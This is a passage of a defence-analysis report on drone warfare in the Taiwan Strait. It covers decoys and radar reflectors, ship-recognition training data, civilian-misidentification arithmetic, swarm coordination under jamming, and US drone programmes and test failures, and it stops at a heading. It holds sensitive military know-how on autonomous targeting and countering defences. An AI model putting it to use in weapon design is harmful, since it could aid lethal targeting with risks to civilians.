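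Weather and decoys impair each type of sensor differently. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese militia vessels (civilian boats whose crews work for the armed forces) to carry radar reflectors, false radio transmitters and false heat sources.

| Sensor | Rain or haze | Night | Possible decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | range may fall to a few km | sees very little | disguised or similar-looking ship |
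| Infrared camera | shorter range | works | heat source |
| Radar | works, with some loss | works | metal reflector |
| Radar-transmission seeker | works | works | false transmitter |

Reflectors are effective because the size of a radar echo depends on shape much more than on size. Three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, send a radar wave straight back to its source. If the edges have length a and the radar's wavelength is λ, the echo is as strong as that of a large sphere with a cross-section of

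σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

For edges of 1 m and a wavelength of 3 cm, this comes to about 4,700 square metres, comparable to a real warship. A small boat towing such a reflector could therefore look like a frigate to a simple radar seeker. Rough seas add unwanted echoes from the waves, called clutter, which can hide a low landing craft.

A drone with both radar and a camera is harder to fool than a drone with only one of them. A reflector on a raft can look like a ship on radar but not on camera, and radar can still help when rain blinds the camera. However, the second sensor adds cost and weight, and the software needs a sensible way to handle conflicting readings.

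A drone that attacks any ship would attack a trawler too, so China would not need to disguise the trawler as a destroyer. If half of the objects in the kill box were militia boats and decoys, and the weapons struck them as often as real targets, the estimated raid would damage about five useful ships instead of ten. Programming the drones to ignore small vessels would recover some of the loss, and a fairly rough measurement of length might be enough to do this. But the drones would then also ignore the landing craft, so this rule suits the outer layer better than the middle one.

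### Training pictures

Recognition software is trained on example images, and no pictures exist of Chinese warships in battle. According to the Belfer Center report, developers typically start with several thousand labelled images of Chinese military equipment. A specialist then checks the program's answers on new pictures, and the developers correct its mistakes. Much of the training material would come from exercises such as the one around Taiwan in May 2024. The report concludes that this material would not be enough to train weapons for a large war.

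A large collection of pictures can still have too little variety to train the software well. China has eight Renhai cruisers and 25 Luyang III destroyers, by the report's count. Even ten thousand photographs of the cruisers would show only eight ships, and if most were taken in daylight and good weather, few would show the ships at night or in bad weather. The software may also learn features that have nothing to do with the ship, such as the harbour behind it.

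Developers can enlarge a small collection of pictures by rotating them, cropping them or adding noise. They can also retrain a network that already recognises other objects, which takes fewer pictures of ships. General image-recognition software has improved quickly since the Belfer Center report appeared in February 2025, so the shortage of pictures may already matter less, but developers would still lack pictures taken in the hardest conditions.

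Synthetic data are artificial pictures made to fill such gaps. One method builds a computer model of a ship and renders it from any angle and in any light. The Belfer Center report favours another method, a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes artificial pictures and a second program is trained to tell them from real ones. Each result is used to improve both programs, so the artificial pictures become more convincing.

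Pettyjohn and Campbell also think more advanced guidance at sea would probably need synthetic data. But synthetic images can look convincing and still be wrong. If the artificial spray or smoke is wrong in the same way every time, the software learns the error, and the Belfer Center report warns that such flaws can grow into large-scale inaccuracies. A generator trained only on peacetime photographs can't reliably show what a damaged ship looks like. Developers therefore have to test the software on real pictures that they kept out of its training.

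Taiwan can collect more images and radar recordings of Chinese ships than most other countries can, and can do so close to where it would need them. Chinese warships and coast guard vessels operate around the island almost every day, and Taiwanese ships and aircraft follow them. One Chinese exercise in October 2024 involved 43 ships, according to the Belfer Center report. Taiwan can photograph the same ships in summer haze and winter monsoon, at dawn and at night, and from the bow as well as the side, and it can record their radar transmissions.

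Taiwan can gather examples of civilian ships even more easily, and they matter just as much, because software trained on hundreds of destroyers but few local fishing boats has not learned to tell the two apart. Taiwan could also fly unarmed drones with the same cameras as the armed ones over its own ferries, trawlers and warships, and record every ship the software misidentifies.

Secrecy makes cooperation with Washington harder. The Belfer Center report says that a model trained on classified pictures has to be classified too, so its developers need security clearances and government-approved computers. Washington might hesitate to put such a model in cheap drones, as it might with the keys for military GPS. Taiwan would have more freedom with a model trained on photographs it took itself.

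### What a 5% error rate means

A single accuracy figure says little about how many civilian ships a drone would attack, because the result also depends on which ships are there. Take a hypothetical classifier that correctly flags 95% of warships and wrongly flags 5% of civilian vessels. The share of flagged ships that are civilian is

civilian share = 0.05C / (0.95W + 0.05C)

where C is the number of civilian vessels and W the number of warships.

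If the kill box contains 200 warships and 20 civilian vessels, the classifier flags on average 190 warships and one civilian vessel, so one flagged ship in 191 is civilian. If it contains five warships and 200 fishing boats, the classifier, with the same error rates, flags on average 4.75 warships and ten fishing boats, so about two-thirds of the flagged ships are civilian.

| Ships in the kill box | Civilian share if drones attack any ship | Civilian share of ships the classifier flags |
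|---|---|---|
| 200 warships, 20 civilian vessels | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 warships, 200 fishing boats | 98% | 68% |

The classifier helps in both cases, but it is far too inaccurate for the second. To bring the civilian share there down to 5%, it would have to misjudge only about one fishing boat in 800, instead of one in 20. Looking at the same boat several times would not necessarily help, because whatever causes an error in one frame is probably still there in the next.

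The Belfer Center report predicts that the strait will resemble the first case, because rising tension would lead shipping companies to divert their vessels, leaving mainly ships that take part in the fighting. This is plausible for container ships and tankers, whose owners and insurers can see a war coming, but less certain for small fishing boats, especially if China conceals the date of the attack. The report also describes how China's maritime militia makes it harder to distinguish government vessels from fishing boats, and counts at least 63 civilian ferries that could carry troops.

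Recognition software may correctly identify a car ferry, but the picture may not show whether it holds tanks or passengers. The ferry's course and its place in the fleet are better evidence than its shape. Whether a drone may lawfully attack such a ship depends on more than the ship's appearance.

### Simple or full autonomy

The Belfer Center report calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan. It argues that if jamming cuts a weapon off from its operator, the weapon has to navigate, identify its target and deal with surprises alone. The premise is sound for the outer layer, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because a weapon such as a sea mine can work without a link and without interpreting anyone's intentions.

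The report's level five requires several abilities, and recognising a ship's type is probably one of the easier ones. The case for the others is weaker because the report describes the strait as having few civilians and clearly military targets. It is also weaker because the report expects such weapons only in 2030 or later, so Taiwan cannot plan on having them for an earlier war.

The report also treats electrical power as a major limit on autonomous weapons. Its example is a 20 kg drone that uses 3,000 W for flight and computing and flies for half an hour. A small computer that can recognise ships needs perhaps 10 to 25 W, less than 1% of the drone's total. Power may limit the large models that level five would require, but it is not a serious obstacle to recognising ships.

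*The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, from the Ukrainian research group Snake Island Institute, argues that large quantities matter more than perfection, since Chinese defences may destroy over half of a wave of drone boats before it arrives. This favours simple weapons, because expensive target-recognition equipment is wasted on a drone that is destroyed on the way. A simple drone can also help by forcing a destroyer to fire an interceptor, whatever the drone was aiming at.

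Drones that can recognize the most important ships could be much more useful. Suppose 30 of the 200 ships in a fleet are large amphibious ships. Drones attacking at random would land 15% of their hits on them. If recognition raised that share to 60%, the amphibious ships would take four times as many hits for the same total. The better drone would then be worth up to four times the price, provided it got through the fleet's defenses as often. Choosing targets well matters most on the first of the fleet's many crossings.

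A rough weapon can be useful against a dense invasion fleet, as Pettyjohn and Campbell argue, but jamming leaves nobody to correct its mistakes, as the Belfer Center paper points out. A moderately selective drone would suit Taiwan better. It would use a small radar to find ships and a camera to reject obvious decoys and fishing boats, and it would give priority to amphibious ships when it could see them clearly. In bad conditions it might have only the radar, and its commander would have to decide before launch whether it should then attack any large ship or none.

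Better recognition may lead drones with the same software and preferences to all choose the same large amphibious ship. Drones that attack the first ship they meet tend to spread out, because they arrive from different directions. The raid estimate already assumes that half of the hits fall on ships that another weapon has hit, and a shared preference could make that share much higher.

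## Whether large numbers require swarming

Drones in a swarm could avoid all attacking the same ship by exchanging information and dividing the targets among themselves. But every drone would then need a radio and coordination software, and jamming can cut the links between drones just as it can cut the link to an operator. Pettyjohn and Campbell plan without swarming, relying on numbers instead and accepting that some drones will be wasted.

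### Salvos, supervised groups and swarms

People often call any large group of drones a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) counts "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine and gives Russia's mass Shahed attacks as an example. Most of these attacks are salvos, in which planners load a route into each drone and time the launches so that the drones arrive together. Each drone follows its route regardless of what happens to the others.

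Software can also let one operator supervise many drones. It keeps them on their routes and away from one another, while the operator decides what each should attack. In a swarm, the operator instead gives the whole group a goal, and the drones divide the tasks among themselves. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes swarming software, and its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the company defines "swarm" narrowly.

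In a jammed strait, salvos, supervised groups and swarms differ mainly in the communication links they need. A salvo needs none after launch, a supervised group needs a link between each drone and the shore, and a swarm needs links among the drones.

### How many pilots a mass attack needs

In the middle layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell want salvos of 15 to 20 medium-range drones to attack landing craft from several directions, simultaneously or in quick succession. Taiwan would launch such salvos against different points along the column at the same time. Ten salvos would put 150 to 200 drones in the air.

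If every drone had its own pilot, the attack would need 150 to 200 pilots and as many video channels. At the Ukrainian rate of three to six people per strike, it would need 450 to 1,200 people.

Target lock hardly changes these numbers. It takes over from the pilot for only about the last 36 seconds of a 12-minute, 20 km flight. If the drones are to arrive together, all the pilots also have to mark their targets at about the same time, so none of them can help with a second drone.

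Preplanned routes reduce the number of people needed far more, because the drones fly most of the way by themselves. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the system.

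Suppose each attack drone needs a pilot for two minutes and the arrivals are spread over ten minutes. One pilot can then handle five drones, and the whole attack needs 30 to 40 pilots. This ratio is realistic for Ukraine. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that a unit there called Lasar's Group has had one operator control a raid of five bombers to save manpower.

A salvo of 20 drones with four pilots would reach the landing craft four at a time. The gaps between groups would give the gunners time to deal with each group in turn, a problem that cargo drones arriving two minutes apart don't have. To arrive all at once, the drones would need either a pilot each or the ability to choose their own targets.

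| How the 150 to 200 drones fly | Pilots | Video channels in use at once |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot for each drone | 150–200 | 150–200 |
| A pilot for each drone, with target lock | 150–200 | 150–200 until the locks |
| Preplanned routes, pilots for the last two minutes, arrivals over ten minutes | 30–40 | 30–40 |
| Preplanned routes, drones choose targets in a kill box | none | none |

Even the last method needs crews to prepare and launch the drones. Under the other three, pilots would still be scarcer than drones. Taiwan's defence ministry has asked for money to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Thunder Tiger, Shield AI demonstrate mission autonomy software* (2026). That is enough for more than a thousand attacks of this size.

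### Why radio channels run out

Two drones that send video on the same frequency interfere with each other if one receiver can pick up both. Many FPV drones send analogue video in a band around 5.8 GHz, which is about 300 MHz wide and has room for roughly eight video feeds without interference. Two hundred feeds would need 25 such bands.

Digital video needs less bandwidth because software compresses it, but jamming cancels much of the gain. By Shannon's formula, a modest video feed of 2 million bits per second fits into a channel 1 MHz wide if the signal is three times as strong as the noise, so 200 feeds would need 200 MHz. If jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, each feed needs at least 14.5 MHz, and 200 of them need 2,900 MHz. A jammer can therefore reduce the number of drones that can fly at once without blocking every channel, because each feed takes up more bandwidth.

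On land, teams can use the same frequency if a hill or enough distance separates them. Over the strait, an antenna 10 m high can receive signals from a drone flying at 50 m from 42 km away, so teams on distant beaches could interfere with one another. Directional antennas would help, but less when many drones converge on the same ships.

The commands for 200 drones, at 3,000 bits per second each, add up to less than a third of one compressed picture.

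Fibre-optic drones need no radio channel. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But each still needs a pilot, and drones converging from several directions could cross one another's cables.

### How drones can share out targets

In the simplest method, each drone reports its position and equipment to a central computer, which sends the nearest suitable drone to each target. This works well until the drones lose contact with the computer.

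Drones can also choose targets by a kind of auction. Each one estimates how well placed it is to attack each ship and broadcasts the result as a bid. The drone with the best bid for a ship targets it, and the losing drones bid for other ships. No drone is in charge, so the group can carry on after losing any of its members.

A newer approach is multi-agent reinforcement learning. Developers let many simulated drones practise together and reward them for what the group achieves, until they learn to divide the work. The drones may behave oddly in situations missing from the simulation.

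None of these methods requires the drones to exchange video. A message with a drone's position, speed and intended target might take 100 bytes, or 800 bits. If 200 drones each broadcast one such message per second, they send 160,000 bits per second in total, less than a tenth of the data in one compressed picture. But if each drone sends a separate copy to every other drone, there are 39,800 messages per second and the total rises to about 32 million bits per second. A badly designed swarm can therefore overload its own network. Swarmer's drones, which usually flew in groups of three, did this at one stage, according to *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal report in To Vima.

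### When jamming cuts the links between drones

Links between neighbouring drones are harder to jam than a link to the shore, because the drones are close together. Suppose two drones with 1 W radios fly 200 m apart, 2 km from a ship with a 10 W jammer. By the formula for the jamming-to-signal ratio, the jamming at each drone is a tenth as strong as the other drone's signal. The jamming and the signal become equally strong about 630 m from the ship, or 6.3 km with a 1,000 W jammer.

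Attacking from different directions, as Pettyjohn and Campbell want, makes a salvo hardest to shoot down, but it removes the advantage and makes it hardest for the drones to stay in touch. Two drones on opposite sides of the ship, each 2 km from it, are 4 km apart, and the jamming is 40 times as strong as their signals to each other. Frequency hopping could overcome this against the small jammer but not against the large one.

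A swarm that loses its links can still attack if its drones agree on their targets before they reach the jammed area and keep to that agreement. However, they can't replace a drone that gunners shoot down or react if a target turns out to be a decoy. A partial loss of contact may cause more confusion. If jamming splits a group in two, each half may assume that the other has crashed and take over its targets, so that two drones attack the same ship.

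### Coordinating without radio

Planners can do much of the coordination before launch by giving each drone its own strip of sea. They can also have each drone choose at random among the acceptable ships it sees, which at least stops them from all attacking the largest.

Drones can adapt a little more if they all run the same program on the same information. Each can then calculate how the group should divide the ships and carry out its own part without sending any messages. But drones rarely have the same information. One ship may block a drone's view of another, or a drone may not know that another drone is missing. Cameras that watch nearby drones can supply some of the missing information, but not at night or across several kilometres.

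Chinese researchers are working on drones that keep operating after they lose contact. A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University published a method called HG-STR in a leading Chinese aeronautics journal in May 2026. According to DroneXL, the method represents the battlefield as a network of different kinds of objects and the relations between them, such as a ridge that blocks a radar's view. A drone that has lost its radio links and can no longer see its target uses this network and what it saw moments earlier to infer where the target has gone. The team reports a 100% kill rate.

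That result comes entirely from simulation, and DroneXL rightly says that a perfect score may reflect the simulator more than the drones. The strait also has fewer features for such a program to use than land does, because there are no ridges or forests at sea, although a cleared lane through a minefield would limit where a landing craft could go.

China has gone further in launching large groups of drones. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, reports that a Chinese state-owned electronics company tested a vehicle that launches 48 fixed-wing drones and, in 2021, a launcher for up to 200. A Chinese air force professor called the second test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one. Ditter finds that the PLA is developing swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan,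 and that its researchers are also studying how to defend ships against swarms, including with high-power microwaves.

### The OFFSET trials

In 2016 the United States released more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets, and the Defense Department reported that they made decisions collectively and adapted their formation. The test showed that so many drones could fly together, but it provided little evidence about how a person would direct them in a fight.

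A later programme, OFFSET, measured this. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started it in 2017 to develop swarms for infantry fighting in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of six trials, held at a mock town in Tennessee. One team's swarms had up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles (Adams, Hamell and Walker, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

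The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. To have the swarm inspect a building, the commander selected the building and the task, and a central computer picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Adams compared this to a quarterback calling a play and making small adjustments, according to Oregon State University.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. An algorithm used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or above as overload. The commander was overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 estimates, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can command a swarm of 100 vehicles.

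The evidence supports this only for experts, since both commanders in the trial had helped develop the system since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual workload from an earlier model instead of measuring it, although visual work is probably a large part of the job. Other team members also supported the commander by watching for accidents and changing batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes in the air.

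The task was also easier than finding a ship, because printed tags that cameras could easily read stood in for enemies and civilians. The vehicles communicated over an LTE mobile network and dropped out when they lost their line of sight to the base station. Over the strait, a commander might lose contact with most of the swarm at once, even with a low workload.

### Group attacks in Ukraine

When To Vima's report appeared, Ukraine had been using Swarmer's software in combat for about a year. It first used the software to lay mines. In a typical attack, a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers fly to a Russian trench. The operator gives them an area to search and permission to attack once they find the position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, which then decide between themselves when to drop their bombs and which goes first.

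An officer whose unit had flown more than a hundred such missions said each took three people instead of nine. At that rate, 200 drones in groups of three would need about 200 people instead of 600. Other units had used up to eight drones at once, and Swarmer had tested 25. If three people could also manage a group of eight, 200 drones would need 75 people.

Analysts called these attacks the first known routine use of swarming in combat. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said they fell short of a full swarm, which might have hundreds of drones reacting together. The drones divide tasks among themselves, so they meet this report's definition of swarming, but how three drones perform is weak evidence of how 20 would. The software also makes each drone more expensive.

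Swarmer's software has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, but that count doesn't show that the groups of drones have grown. In the Ukrainian examples from the second half of 2026, one operator supervised five bombers, and cargo drones flew planned routes. These are advances in supervision more than in swarming. They suggest that Ukraine needs software mostly to relieve a shortage of pilots, and that software can do this without drones negotiating with one another.

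### The Cheng Kung simulation

Taiwan's public research on swarming is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 its Ocean Affairs Council, which oversees the coast guard, announced that a team at National Cheng Kung University had simulated two fleets of ten drones flying at the same time, for use in patrols. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* connects the project to Chinese pressure short of war, including civilian ships damaging undersea cables.

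The team modelled three existing aircraft, the JUMP-20, V-BAT and Flexrotor, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. It used multi-agent reinforcement learning to assign tasks and plan routes. Within a formation, some drones follow a leader, and the software keeps them at least 100 feet (about 30 m) apart vertically, according to 報新聞's *海委會補助成大研發無人機群飛系統 完成20架同步模擬* (2026).

The simulation is useful preparation because it involves three aircraft types with different speeds and turning circles, which are harder to coordinate than 20 identical drones. But a simulation accounts for salt spray, or a radio that fades when the aircraft banks, only if someone programs it in. The team still has to connect the software to real flight hardware, build it into a prototype and fly it at sea. A successful flight would show only that the drones can patrol together, without the jamming and heavy losses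 that an attack would add.

### What a swarm adds to a salvo

If 20 drones each pick a target at random from a wave of 20 landing craft, the chance that no drone picks a particular craft is (19/20)²⁰, or 36%. On average, about seven craft would escape attack. A swarm could send one drone to each craft.

The swarm's advantage shrinks when some drones fail. If half of them miss or are shot down, the swarm hits ten craft and the random salvo hits about eight. A random salvo would need 27 or 28 drones to hit ten. Judged only by the number of craft hit, swarming is worth paying for only if it adds less than about 40% to the price of a drone. If planners could assign each drone a different craft in advance, the drones would get the same ten hits without communicating by radio.

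But one hit may not stop a landing craft. If it takes three, drones that spread out evenly achieve almost nothing, and 20 drones choosing targets at random would stop a craft in only about one attack in four. If 18 of the drones attacked three craft in groups of six, they would stop two on average. Concentrating the attack therefore matters more than avoiding duplication, and planners can achieve some concentration by aiming each salvo at a short stretch of the column.

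A swarm could improve on this by switching targets as soon as a craft was out of action. If half the drones hit, the three hits needed to stop a craft would take six drones on average, so 20 drones could stop about three craft. But the drones would have to attack in sequence, which again helps the gunners, and a drone's camera may not show whether a smoking craft can still reach the beach.

In the outer layer, Pettyjohn and Campbell assume in their raid estimate that half of the hits fall on ships already hit, so perfect coordination could at most double the number of ships damaged from their estimate of two or three. Communication could help more with finding the fleet. If the first drone to find the ships broadcast their position, drones that had strayed off course could turn towards them. This would take one short message rather than a full swarm, but the transmission could reveal the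 drone, and the PLA might learn to send false messages.

The Diplomat's *The Drone Swarm Paradox in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) questions whether masses of cheap drones suit the sea at all. It points out that Ukraine's drone boats often worked alongside cruise missiles. It also argues that fighting over longer distances calls for larger warheads, jam-resistant satellite links and autonomous guidance, which would make the drones too expensive to lose in large numbers. The case for larger warheads is strong for attacks on destroyers but weaker for attacks on landing craft near the shore. Supervised drones need the satellite links, but a salvo on preplanned routes does not. If anything, the cost argument is a reason to build the cheapest drones without swarming.

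The case for swarming is stronger for drone boats. The defence ministry's request includes 1,320 of them, fewer than one for every 150 attack drones, so each wasted boat matters more. They also spend hours at sea, which leaves time to exchange a few messages before they come near the fleet's jammers. In July 2026 the American company Shield AI and Taiwan's Thunder Tiger tested several boats together off Pingtung, in southern Taiwan. *Shield AI and Thunder Tiger demo autonomous USV swarm in Taiwan* (Liao, 2026) reports that the boats carried out surveillance without direct human control, and TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* adds that they identified and escorted a vessel. Escorting one vessel is much easier than dividing up the targets in a defended fleet, but the test used real boats at sea, unlike the Cheng Kung simulation.

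## What autonomy US drones have and how they have performed

Shield AI, whose software ran the boats off Pingtung, is also adding that software to LUCAS, a cheap American one-way attack drone. US forces have fired LUCAS drones at Iran since February 2026. LUCAS comes closer than any other American drone in service to what Pettyjohn and Campbell want for the outer layer. Hitting a moving ship in a jammed strait would be much harder for it than hitting a building, and how much harder depends partly on where US forces launch it.

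### Range and time in the air

LUCAS can fly about 822 km, according to Army Recognition's *LUCAS FLM 136*. It could not reach Taiwan from Guam, which is more than three times that distance away. Taiwan is within range of Okinawa, but the invasion fleet would be on the far side of Taiwan, about 700 km from Okinawa. This leaves roughly 100 km, or half an hour at 50 m/s, for finding the ships. Without GPS, correcting for wind drift alone could use up much of that margin.

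The other two drones most often discussed for the Pacific, the Altius-600M and the Switchblade 600, can't make the trip because their ranges are about 440 km and 40 km. US forces would have to launch them from Taiwan, a nearby island, or a ship or aircraft. The Altius could reach Taiwan from Yonaguni, a Japanese island about 110 km away, if Japan agreed. LUCAS could also be launched from ships. Defense One (2026) reports that the *Santa Barbara*, a small warship, test-launched one in the Persian Gulf in December 2025. But a ship close enough to Taiwan to shorten the drone's flight much would be well within range of Chinese missiles.

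### What each drone does on board

The Switchblade 600 has the least to do on its own. Its operator chooses the target, and the drone uses an internal navigation system, an ordinary camera and an infrared camera to find and hit the target. The Belfer Center report quotes the marketing chief of AeroVironment (now AV), the drone's maker, as saying that the drone can lock onto a target and hold its course towards it. The operator can still call off the attack while the link works. This terminal guidance is much like the Ukrainian target lock, and the weapon is semi-autonomous under the US directive.

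Anduril's Altius-600 is a small winged drone that can carry sensors, radios or, in the 600M version, a warhead. The Belfer Center report describes the 600M as capable of "independently identifying and striking" targets such as armoured vehicles and fortified positions. A drone used that way would count as autonomous under the directive. The report doesn't list ships among the targets or give any test results, and US commanders might not let the drone identify and strike targets independently. The Pentagon has not disclosed how autonomous any of these weapons are.

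The American company SpektreWorks copied LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System) from Iran's Shahed-136, originally so that US troops could practise against something similar. Each drone costs about $35,000, according to TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities*, though DefenseScoop gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the whole family. According to Army Recognition, the drone follows a preset route by GPS and inertial navigation, an operator watches the video and confirms the target, and the onboard computer then flies the final dive. Some LUCAS drones have a satellite link, so the operator can be far beyond the horizon.

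| Drone | Range | Navigation | Target selection | Terminal guidance | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | about 40 km | internal system | operator | on board | little made public |
| Altius-600M | up to about 440 km | little made public | reportedly possible on board | on board | little made public |
| LUCAS | about 822 km | GPS and inertial, preset route | operator | on board | Shield AI is adding it |

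As described, LUCAS therefore needs satellites both to determine its position and to let a person choose the target. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to jam both kinds of signal. DefenseScoop lists anti-jamming features among the drone's strengths but doesn't explain them. If both signals failed, the drone could still use its inertial system to fly to preset coordinates, which may be accurate enough to hit an airfield but not a ship that has moved since the coordinates were set.

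Shield AI's Hivemind software is supposed to reduce this dependence. Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* dates the announcement to 19 May 2026 and says one operator will supervise several drones while the software handles navigation and coordination. If air defences shoot some down, the rest change their routes. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, argues that "mass without coordination is limited in value", a claim Pettyjohn and Campbell would dispute.

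SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms with Hivemind Software* quotes Shield AI as saying that LUCAS drones can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Tapped to Bring Hivemind to LUCAS Drone Program* says that people will keep control of any decision to strike. Both can be true if the drones fly and divide up the work on their own but need an operator's approval to attack. If a drone lost its link, its operator would have to have approved the attack in advance. If that approval covered any ship the drone happened to find, the drone would be selecting the target itself.

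### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative, which aimed to give US forces "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed weapons within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and Sherman, puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Pentagon named the Switchblade 600 as part of the initiative in May 2024 and the Altius-600 that November.

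On 20 November 2024, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced two sets of software awards. Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero were to write software that lets drones of different types work together. Four other companies, including Viasat, were to write software to keep drones in contact when an enemy disrupts their communications. The awards came 15 months into a two-year programme, which left little time to get the software working on drones that other companies had built.

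Replicator's deadline was the end of August 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite a former DIU official who said that US forces had received "hundreds" of the weapons by June 2025 and that thousands more were on contract. Hicks and Sherman designed the programme and defend it, but they had left government by then and write that they don't know whether it met its goal. The programme then passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, a move that the Wall Street Journal attributed partly to delays.

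Since then, money has not been the obstacle. In May 2026, Forecast International described the group as a $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare, more than 50 times what Replicator had cost. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and people (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Hegseth's reason was that the technology was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy it.

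The Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January and for initial capability by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, although the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The Belfer Center report plans around 2027, the year by which US officials believe the PLA wants to be able to invade. If the command opens that October, it would do little in a war that year except send out drones that others had already bought.

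### Jamming trials in Alaska

The most informative public test took place near Fairbanks in June 2025. DIU wanted cheap long-range drones that could find and hit a target while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications. *Jammed and confused* (Defense News, 2025) is a first-hand account of part of the four-day trial. AV brought a prototype with experimental software and a navigation system that didn't need satellites, and a smaller company, Dragoon, brought a drone that takes off vertically.

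On the second day AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* describes a drone that searched the ground for a target it had been programmed to recognise, dived at it and missed by about 80 feet (24 m). That drone was trying to find and attack a target without help, as Pettyjohn and Campbell want drones to do over the strait. A drone that was off by 24 m would miss a tank but might still hit a 150 m destroyer seen from the side.

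By the end, both companies' drones had scored some hits and were landing closer to their targets. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project for DIU, said it was too early to tell whether jamming or software bugs had caused the failures. He added that if the United States had to go to war the next day, it would not have what it needed.

Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon overhauls drone policy after Alaska test failures* reports that the soldiers' jamming equipment was often ineffective, so the drones may have failed in conditions milder than a Chinese fleet would create. The radios tested in Alaska did somewhat better. Defense Daily's *Electronic Warfare Testing Demonstrating Warfighters Need Options For Drone Communications* says that some worked, some were promising and some were not ready.

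Two prototypes tested over four days are a small sample, and both companies have since had a year and a half to improve them. The project also included two Ukrainian companies, each paired with an American software firm, which tested their drones in Ukraine. One of them had met the contract's requirements by the time of the Alaska trial. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), Emeneker had originally wanted to hold the jamming tests in Ukraine because nowhere else was as good. A drone that could meet DIU's standard under jamming therefore probably existed in mid-2025, but a Ukrainian company had built its airframe.

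DIU had even more trouble finding a buyer. It had spent months offering the drones to the armed services, but none had agreed to take them because each wanted something made to its own requirements.

### Drone boats, the Altius and the 2026 competitions

The US Navy's drone boats had at least two accidents in the summer of 2025. In a test off California in July, one boat stalled and another ran into it, went over its deck and fell back into the water. Reuters obtained video of the collision, which involved boats from two American companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters traced the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software that other companies had added. The Pentagon's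 Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris, which said it stood by the safety and capability of its product.

Anduril's software had similar trouble. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running it had stopped during a Navy exercise that May, in which crews were launching and recovering about 30 boats. The boats had rejected their commands and idled as a safety measure. Anduril and L3Harris were two of the three companies that DIU had chosen a year earlier to make Replicator's weapons work together. The accidents suggest that coordination software had problems to solve even when no enemy was attacking the boats.

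According to the same article, soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using their Altius drones in 2024 after the drones crashed and missed their targets. Reuters reported that two more had crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons quickly and don't point to a basic flaw in its technology. That is a fair defence of the Florida crashes, since tests exist to find faults, but it is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were using the drone in combat. Still, one unit's experience with drones delivered in 2023 or 2024 is limited evidence about those that Anduril makes now.

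In 2026 the Pentagon began to buy small attack drones through competitions, under a programme called Drone Dominance. It invited 25 companies to the first, which opened at Fort Benning in Georgia in February, and planned to order tens of thousands of drones from the winners at about $5,000 each. Military pilots flew the drones. The competition is a sensible way to find a good FPV drone for the last 5 km, but its scores are weak evidence of how well a drone would fly 700 km without a pilot.

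### LUCAS in the war with Iran

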